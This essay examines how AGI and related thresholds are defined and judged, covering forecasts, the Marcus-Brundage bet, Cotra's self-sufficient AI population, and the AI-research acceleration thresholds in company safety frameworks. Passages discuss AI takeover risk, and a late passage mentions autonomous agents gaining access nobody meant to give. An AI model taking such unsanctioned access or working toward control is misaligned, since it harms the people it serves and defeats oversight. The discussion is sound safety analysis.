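In 2026, Metaculus still listed its question about weakly general AI as open. The median forecast was September 3, 2027, and the middle half of forecasts ran from September 2026 to November 2029. The median for the stricter question was November 2030.

Forecast dates have moved a lot. The Decoder reported at one point that the median forecast for weakly general AI was January 2026, down from October 2042 about a year earlier. The forecasters may have had good reasons for the change, but by October 2025 the median had slipped to October 2027, and January 2026 passed with the question still open.

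If "near" refers to time, "near-AGI" describes a forecast, not a particular system. Saying that AGI is two years away doesn't distinguish Astra from a spreadsheet. The system that eventually qualifies might have a completely different design from today's models. Sarma and colleagues report that some credible forecasters, including leaders of AI companies, expect AGI within one to four years. Those forecasts are a good reason to prepare, but they don't show that any existing model nearly qualifies.

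Companies also forecast AI that only resembles AGI. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes Anthropic's March 2025 advice to the US government, in which the company said it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Anthropic describes this as AI that can, among other things, match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, which no person can do.

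### The Marcus-Brundage tasks

In December 2024, the AI skeptic Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage bet on a longer list of tasks. If AI can do eight of the ten by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000. They agreed that eight successes would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI.

A panel of judges will decide whether each task was technically feasible with modest resources, such as $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work, so a task can count even if nobody has attempted it. Developers may tailor a system to a task to some degree, which is looser than Metaculus's rule, but ten completely separate systems wouldn't qualify. The judges will have to decide how much tailoring is too much.

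The judges haven't ruled yet, so the last column of the table is only an estimate of how things stood in December 2026:

| Task | Level | Likely status |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film, know when to laugh and answer questions about it | Ordinary adult | Unclear |
| Read a new novel and answer questions that go beyond the literal text | Ordinary adult | Probably feasible |
| Write engaging obituaries of New York Times quality without made-up facts | Ordinary adult | Unclear |
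| Learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours | Ordinary adult | Strong evidence from small games |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without made-up cases | Expert | Probably feasible |
| Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | Expert | Long enough, but not shown to be bug-free |
| Write Pulitzer-caliber books with little or no human help | Top of the field | No known example |
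| Write Oscar-caliber screenplays with little or no human help | Top of the field | No known example |
| Make Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries with little or no human help | Top of the field | Arguably done, in mathematics |
| Turn written proofs into a form that a computer can check | Top of the field | Probably feasible |

The evidence on games has changed fastest. In April 2026, Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games* described a paper by researchers who thought a language model would almost certainly fail at a game it had never seen. By September, Astra could finish nearly all of ARC-AGI-3's private games. Those games are small, so the result doesn't quite cover "almost any" video game.

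For code, the best evidence is a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a processor can run. According to Banyan Hill, teams of Claude agents took two weeks and less than $20,000 to write one that could compile the Linux kernel and was about 100,000 lines long. That is ten times the required length. But *I underestimated AI capabilities again* notes that agents' work on such projects is not perfect, and "bug-free" is a very demanding standard.

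The evidence for legal briefs is weaker. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes a legal software company that compares Astra's approach to a discerning lawyer's, but the praise comes from OpenAI's own announcement.

For scientific discovery, the strongest case is the recent proof of the Riemann hypothesis with AI. There is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, so the judges would have to decide whether a proof counts as "Nobel-caliber" science. They would also need to track what each system did, because Astra only helped to formalize OpenAI's proposed Navier–Stokes proof, as AGI Society notes. That work is evidence for the last task, although the clarified rules require success on all 20 of 20 papers from different areas.

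Brundage would win even if AI failed at both books and screenplays, provided it did everything else. But four of the ten tasks are at the top of a field, and a system can miss only two tasks, so it must manage at least two of those four, which almost no human could do. A reader commenting on Marcus and Brundage's announcement objected that the Pulitzer, Oscar and Nobel tasks go well beyond AGI and are closer to superintelligence. This seems right. Eight successes would be very strong evidence of generality, but they are too much to require as a minimum for human-level intelligence.

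The ordinary tools all score zero. Two systems that each do eight of the ten tasks could still be very different, since there are 45 possible pairs of tasks that a system could fail.

### Clear cases without a sharp edge

A word is vague if it has clear cases but no sharp boundary. "Bald" is vague because no single hair makes the difference between a man who is bald and one who isn't. "AGI" is vague in the same way. A calculator doesn't qualify, and a machine that could learn and do any job as well as people do would qualify under most definitions. Todd treats generality and capability as continuous scales, so many systems fall in between.

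"Near-AGI" is vague in two ways, since it specifies neither where AGI begins nor how close counts as near. A vague term can still be useful. For example, a doctor can treat baldness without counting hairs. But vagueness causes problems when a contract or a forecast depends on a borderline case.

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving compares progress towards AGI to driving to the Bay Area, the region around San Francisco. Far away, everyone agrees on where they are going, but as they approach, they disagree more about where the Bay Area begins. Suppose two passengers know exactly where the car is, but one thinks the Bay Area starts at Gilroy and the other at San Jose, about 30 miles further on. In Los Angeles, 300 miles from Gilroy, their estimates of the remaining distance differ by about 10%. In Gilroy, neither has changed their mind, but one thinks they have arrived and the other thinks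 they have 30 miles to go.

The comparison explains a lot of the argument over Astra, but it makes progress look like driving along a single road, when an AI can be far past human level in mathematics and well short of it in memory. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that AGI has no clear finish line because the different capabilities won't arrive at the same time.

*AGI is not a milestone*, from AI as Normal Technology, contrasts AGI with the first atomic bomb, whose explosion left no doubt that the Manhattan Project had succeeded. It argues that no AI capability threshold has that kind of special significance. That may be true, but a threshold, like the age of majority, can be useful without marking a natural boundary.

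### Whether AGI is relative to a list of tasks

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, goes further and argues that claims about AGI are undefined, not even false, unless the speaker specifies four things. These are a family of tasks, a distribution that sets how often each task comes up, a way to score performance, and a budget of time, computing and other resources. A system's generality is then its average score:

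G = the sum, over all tasks, of (probability of the task × score on the task)

A spreadsheet would be fully general if every task were a sum, so the usual sense of "general" must assume a much wider distribution of tasks, which people rarely write down.

Majumdar then argues that AGI is fragile. Even a good system fails some tasks, and he calls these a "cliff set" if a tiny change to the task distribution would be enough to include them. A system could therefore count as AGI under one distribution but not under an almost identical one.

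It is mathematically possible for an arbitrarily small change in the tasks to end a system's AGI status, but this matters less than it sounds. Suppose AGI requires success on 95% of tasks and a system succeeds on 96%. If 2% of the tasks are replaced with ones it always fails, its success rate falls to about 94.1% (0.98 × 96%), and it no longer qualifies. But it can still do nearly everything it could before. As long as scores run from 0 to 1, as Majumdar usually assumes, changing 2% of the tasks can't move the average by more than 0.02. An arbitrarily small change can end a system's AGI status only if the system was exactly at the threshold. A system that succeeded on 99% of tasks would still qualify comfortably after the 2% change.

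This version of the argument, like vagueness, is mostly about borderline cases. A more serious version measures change by how similar the tasks are. If rewording almost any question could make a system fail, then a distribution of very similar tasks could greatly lower its average score. This would be a real weakness, but it doesn't follow from the definition, so each system would have to be tested for it.

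Majumdar's last argument is that no computable procedure can certify AGI correctly in every case. It relies on Rice's theorem, which shows that no program can always tell from another program's code whether it has a given nontrivial behavior. But testers don't need a method that works for every possible program. If the list of tasks is finite and each has a time limit, they can run the system on all of them, or on a random sample if the list is too long. A system that passes all 300 tasks in a random sample very probably fails less than 1% of the whole list, which is a much stronger guarantee than a driving test gives.

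His main premise is still sound, because any claim about generality needs a range of tasks. But a measure that depends on a choice can still be useful. Measured inflation, for example, depends on which goods statisticians include in the shopping basket, and they publish the list of those goods.

### The strictest defensible definition

The conditions examined so far can be combined into one demanding definition. A system would be an AGI if it met all four of these:

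1. **A floor on every ability.** It scores at or above the 5th percentile of adults on each of DeepMind's ten faculties.
2. **Unfamiliar tasks.** It learns tasks that its developers couldn't have prepared for, with no more instruction or practice than a new employee would get.
3. **Completion without help.** In several unrelated jobs, after the usual training for each, it finishes at least 80% of tasks that take a skilled person a working week, and nobody corrects it along the way.
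4. **One system.** Nobody changes the model or its harness between tasks.

Other numbers could be chosen, but stricter ones are hard to defend. Requiring at least median performance on every faculty would probably exclude most adults, and no one can currently measure 99% reliability on long tasks.

The table shows what each condition would exclude by itself. The last column covers an imaginary toolbox of narrow programs, each built to pass one of the ability tests, with a launcher that picks the right program.

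| Condition | Spreadsheet | Smartphone | Chess engine | Search engine | Toolbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor on every ability | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded | Allowed |
| Unfamiliar tasks | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| Completion without help | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded, except in chess | Excluded | Probably excluded |
| One system | Allowed | Depends on whether apps are separate systems | Allowed | Allowed | Depends on whether the launcher counts |

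The floor alone excludes all the ordinary tools, and so does the condition about unfamiliar tasks. The single-system rule adds little here. It matters for Metaculus's question because developers know the four tasks in advance and could combine a separate program for each. They can't do that when the tasks are new.

GPT-6 Astra's result is unknown because nobody has published its scores on the ten faculties. It may have trouble meeting the third condition, since it failed most of the projects in the Remote Labor Index and METR's working-week figure normally assumes 50% success, not 80%.

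The definition also excludes some people and machines that it probably shouldn't. The floors would exclude Henry Molaison, blind people (unless the testers allowed other senses), a sizable minority of other adults, and a system that ran a company well but had very poor vision. The second condition would exclude a machine that had the skills of every profession but couldn't learn new ones.

The ban on help is too strict if it covers ordinary questions, because a good employee asks what the client wants before starting. A fairer rule would allow the system the help a human worker in the same job would get.

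## Thresholds tied to particular consequences

An AI can have major consequences without being generally intelligent, so some researchers have stopped trying to define general intelligence. They pick a consequence they care about and define the capability that would produce it. Todd suggests six thresholds of this kind, including AI that can automate coding, AI research, science as a whole, or the production of its own chips and solar panels. Holden Karnofsky's "transformative AI" is similar but specifies only the size of the change.

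### A population of AIs that needs no people

Ajeya Cotra proposed one of the most demanding of these thresholds, the "self-sufficient AI population", in Planned Obsolescence in January 2026. This is a group of AI systems, together with their chips, power plants, factories and robots, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

The AIs would first have to keep the power on, which means operating robots that repair and eventually replace everything the chips depend on. They would also have to multiply, and could begin by making their code more efficient so that more copies fit on the same hardware. Once those savings ran out, they would need to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and put up new buildings and power stations. Over longer periods they would face shortages of raw materials, pollution from their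 own industry and occasional geomagnetic storms. Cotra thinks they would have to make scientific discoveries well beyond what people know now.

No productivity tool comes close to passing this test. A phone's battery would be flat within days, and a search engine would stop when the backup generators at its data centers ran out of fuel. A spreadsheet or a chess engine can do nothing to keep its own computer running. GPT-6 Astra would also fail, because nobody has given it robots that could maintain a power grid. A single adult would fail because one person can't reproduce alone, but the test applies to populations, and humans have sustained theirs for about 300,000 years.

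(Bacteria have been passing it for much longer. A population can clearly sustain itself without general intelligence, and a simple robot that built copies of itself out of sand might do the same. But AIs that run on anything like today's chips would need one of the most complicated supply chains in the world.)

The threshold depends on what people have built as well as on what AI can do. If an AI could run every power plant but people still did the physical work, there might be too few robots to replace them if they died. DeepMind's levels deliberately ignore deployment, but Cotra considers it an advantage that the threshold depends on it. She expects companies to automate the production of AI as soon as they can, and thinks that anyone who doesn't expect this has a substantive disagreement with her about the future.

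Cotra prefers this gruesome example to "bloodless" phrases such as "cognitive tasks" and "virtually all", which she thinks lose people's attention. She thinks a self-sufficient AI population could exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten. She bets that many people who say AGI is already here would find that forecast crazy. If so, asking about her threshold would reveal a disagreement that people can miss when they talk about "AGI".

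She chose it because she studies whether AI could take over the world. AIs that killed everyone before they were self-sufficient would be killing themselves too. But they might take control much earlier, while they still needed people for some physical work, so she warns against waiting for this threshold before adopting safeguards.

It would also be hard to tell when AI had reached this threshold, since nobody can run the experiment. Cotra expects a period in which AIs do most of the research, robots are common, and no one is sure how replaceable the remaining people are. A partial test might be to run a power station and the factories that make its spare parts for a year with no staff.

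### From automated coders to superintelligence

The AI Futures Project uses a series of thresholds that begins much closer to the present. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines five:

- **Automated coder.** It can do all the coding at a company or other project that is trying to build AGI, replacing the entire coding staff.
- **Superhuman AI researcher.** It can do all the project's AI research as well. This takes "research taste", the ability to choose promising directions and learn from experiments.
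- **Superintelligent AI researcher.** The gap between it and the project's best human researcher is twice the gap between that researcher and the median one.
- **Top-human-expert-dominating AI.** It is at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
- **Artificial superintelligence.** The gap between it and the best humans is twice the gap between them and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks.

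None of the first three has to be general. An automated coder could be very bad at law or nursing and still matter a great deal, because it would speed up the development of later systems.

The ordinary tools meet none of the five thresholds, although a compiler might have met a looser definition of the first. IBM called its FORTRAN compiler of 1957 an "automatic coding system" because it wrote the machine instructions that programmers had been writing by hand. The programmers kept their jobs and wrote FORTRAN instead. The first threshold excludes the compiler because it requires the AI to replace the whole coding staff.

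The word "twice" is harder to interpret. Suppose the median researcher makes one useful discovery a year and the best makes ten. If the gap is a difference, it is nine discoveries, and a superintelligent AI would make 28 a year, which is ten plus twice nine. If the gap is a ratio, the best researcher is ten times as productive as the median, and the AI would have to be 100 times as productive as the best, making 1,000 discoveries a year. The threshold therefore depends heavily on how people measure research ability.

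The last two definitions also use "virtually all cognitive tasks", the kind of phrase Cotra wanted to avoid. Such a phrase may be unavoidable in defining superintelligence, whose consequences would reach well beyond AI research.

Reaching one milestone doesn't show how soon the next will follow, so someone who learned that an automated coder existed might have months or many years to prepare for superintelligence. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, gives a 30% chance that superintelligence arrives within a year of the automated coder and a 60% chance within three years.

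### Company thresholds for automating AI research

AI companies use similar thresholds in their safety frameworks, which set out the capabilities that call for stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) singles out AI research because faster progress there could bring every other dangerous capability sooner. The table paraphrases the main thresholds in the frameworks of Anthropic (July 2026), OpenAI (April 2025) and Google DeepMind (September 2025).

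| Company | Threshold based on speed | Threshold based on replacing researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI capabilities improve twice as fast as they would without much help from AI | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers, at no more than about five times the cost |
| OpenAI, "High" | As useful as giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | None |
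| OpenAI, "Critical" | A new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | A superhuman research scientist |
| Google DeepMind | AI progress substantially faster than in 2020–2024, for example twice as fast | AI could do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost |

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to sufficiently reduce the risks of a model that reaches the High threshold before deploying it. A model that reaches the Critical threshold requires safeguards even during development. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that this framework was still the foundation of its approach.

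Anthropic's speed threshold, which it calls "dramatic acceleration", is the most detailed. The company must "observe or expect" progress at twice both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation caused much of the doubling, and further acceleration must seem likely if the trend continues.

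Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. If computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold. Gains multiply from year to year, so doubling the rate requires an 81-fold gain in one year, not an 18-fold gain.

### Good tools and faster staff

OpenAI's High threshold is the easiest for a mere tool to meet, because it depends on how much the system helps researchers. Software libraries already do the calculus for training a network, which AI researchers would otherwise have to do by hand. The 2024 baseline rules out tools that people were already using, but a new library could in principle be as useful as an engineer without understanding anything.

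As with transformative AI, admitting a narrow tool is a mistake only if someone takes the threshold as evidence of AGI.

An earlier version of Anthropic's policy also left readers unsure whether AI had to double the rate of progress or the productivity of researchers. Anthropic (2026) specified in April that it meant progress. The two can be very different. Suppose a project takes 100 days, 50 of work and 50 of waiting for experiments to run. If AI makes the staff 12 times as productive while they are working, their work takes about 4 days and the whole project takes about 54, so the project goes only 1.85 times as fast.

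It also matters whether AI leads the work or merely contributes to it. According to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026), Claude has led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development since August and takes part in more than 90%. A threshold based on participation would be almost worthless, since programmers also use text editors in nearly all their work.

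### Estimated and measured speed-ups

Asking staff how much faster they work is easy, but their answers are unreliable. In *wunan's shortform*, wunan discusses an Anthropic system card (the report that accompanies a new model) in which heavy users estimated their own speed-up at a median of 2x and a mean of over 3x. wunan didn't believe these estimates, because of an experiment by METR.

In that experiment, run in early 2025, 16 experienced programmers worked on open-source projects they knew well. For each of 246 tasks, METR decided at random whether they could use AI. The programmers expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had reduced it by 20%, but they took 19% longer with AI.

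Those tools are long out of date, so we can't use the result to estimate how much current models help. But it does show that skilled people can misjudge whether AI sped them up or slowed them down, even just after doing the work. METR later had trouble repeating the experiment, partly because some programmers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, which probably hid some of the largest gains.

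Newer estimates are much higher. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic employees with access to its best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Meanwhile, scores on the company's benchmark index were rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025.

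Both figures could be right, as the 100-day project shows. But Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because employees put little effort into their answers and individual gains don't amount to company-wide acceleration.

Surveys can also make AI seem less risky than the evidence justifies. In February 2026 Anthropic used a survey to help argue that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found that the survey hardly supported it. The sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing response as a no.

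### How Anthropic judged its own models

Because Anthropic's threshold refers to progress, the company can use benchmark trends instead of opinions. That still didn't produce a clear answer in 2026:

| Date | Source | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | Opus 4.6 is below an earlier threshold, but ruling this out is "increasingly difficult" |
| August | Anthropic's public risk report | Progress has accelerated by less than a factor of 2 |
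| November 5 | METR | The models of mid-July had plausibly crossed the threshold |
| November 9 | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model hasn't met the threshold, though the assessment is uncertain |
| November 10 | Anthropic's filing for its stock offering | The company has met the threshold, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress |

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But METR calculated that the figures in the private version of the August report implied an acceleration of 1.97, according to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations still leaned towards thinking the models hadn't crossed the threshold by then. Cotra, who now works at METR, read the evidence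 available in November differently, and Zvi quotes her as saying that the threshold already seemed to have been crossed.

The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far too small to measure. The 95% confidence interval for the later estimate of 1.9 runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so the threshold is well inside it. The estimate also depends on which models are included. It was about 1.7 in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 and rose to 1.9 when METR added newer models that Anthropic hadn't released.

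Toby Ord gets a lower figure. As Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Ord argues that Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually produces a one-off jump in ability. If that jump is excluded from the trend, progress is only about 1.4 times as fast. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies that the benchmark scores weren't METR's main reason for its conclusion, just the only part of its analysis that Anthropic hadn't redacted.

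The cause is uncertain too. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power wasn't responsible, and it attributes roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI. If that is right, Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's contribution (1 + 0.2 × 0.9 ≈ 1.2). But METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, conceded that this makes METR's work harder to check but defended the redactions, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could help others go faster.

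It is reasonable to let expectations count, because the research behind an acceleration is already finished by the time it shows up in benchmark scores, and Anthropic admits that it has missed one until afterwards. But outsiders can't check Anthropic's forecast because, as Zinner points out, the filing doesn't specify which future models the company means, how much acceleration it expects or when.

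OpenAI's threshold has had even less outside scrutiny. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* points out that independent groups tested GPT-5.5 for biological and cybersecurity risks, but none evaluated it for self-improvement. It also criticizes OpenAI for giving no criterion for a "superhuman" research scientist, a serious omission when models already beat people at parts of the job.

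### Whether any threshold is a milestone

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who write AI as Normal Technology, think a company's announcement that it had built AGI would give nobody a reason to act. Their case rests on four premises:

1. A milestone has to be observable and have immediate effects.
2. AGI isn't observable, because no level of capability has any special significance.
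3. Its economic effects would take decades, because businesses would first need to develop products, train workers and reorganize, and governments would need to adapt their laws.
4. Capability isn't power, so no level of capability makes it impossible for people to stay in control.

They conclude that people can tell only in retrospect whether a system was transformative.

To support the second premise, they imagine a much better version of OpenAI's o3 that can find and run any software it needs. Asked to play chess, it would download a chess engine and beat everyone. It might satisfy several definitions of AGI and still fail badly at many real tasks. That is a good argument against a single line for AGI, but it applies less to narrower thresholds. People could see whether an AI company still employed programmers. (They might not notice the day it stopped needing them.)

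Much historical evidence supports the third premise. Narayanan and Kapoor note that even during the Industrial Revolution, annual growth averaged less than 3%. But Cotra expects the AI industry to be an exception. It has few regulations, its staff like new technology, and its companies are already automating their own research as fast as they can. She doubts that adoption there would lag behind capability by more than a couple of years. Anthropic's figures support her view, since the share of research that Claude leads rose from almost nothing to about a quarter within 2026. An AI company can use AI to build better AI without waiting for hospitals and schools, which may well take decades to adopt it. Her view is less secure for mines and power stations, which a self-sufficient population would also need.

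Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to move to whatever work machines can't yet do, as they have in the past. Todd replies that an AI that can do nearly everything would amount to extra labor and could cause explosive growth, which electricity and computers never did.

The last tasks that AI can't do matter because they limit total output. Suppose AI does 90% of all work instantly and everyone moves to the remaining 10%. Output can then rise at most tenfold, because people still have to do the rest. At 99% the limit is a hundredfold. At 100% the number of people no longer limits output, though chips, energy and raw materials still do. Getting close to complete generality is therefore significant in a way that Narayanan and Kapoor deny. Much of the dispute depends on whether some valuable work will always need people.

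The fourth premise is partly right, since an AI that understands banking perfectly can't move anyone's money without access to an account. But The Indian Express mentions several high-profile hacking incidents in 2026 involving autonomous AI agents, so a capable system can sometimes get access that nobody meant to give it.

Regulators had nothing to act on when Jensen Huang posted that "AGI has arrived", but Anthropic's determination came with a list of measures. The company plans to log all critical AI development, have AI search the logs for threats from employees and from AI systems, and pursue ambitious security research. These are mostly goals rather than binding commitments, and Anthropic says it can't promise to follow its stricter recommendations for the whole industry on its own. After announcing that it had met the threshold, Anthropic said only that it was "evaluating the implications".
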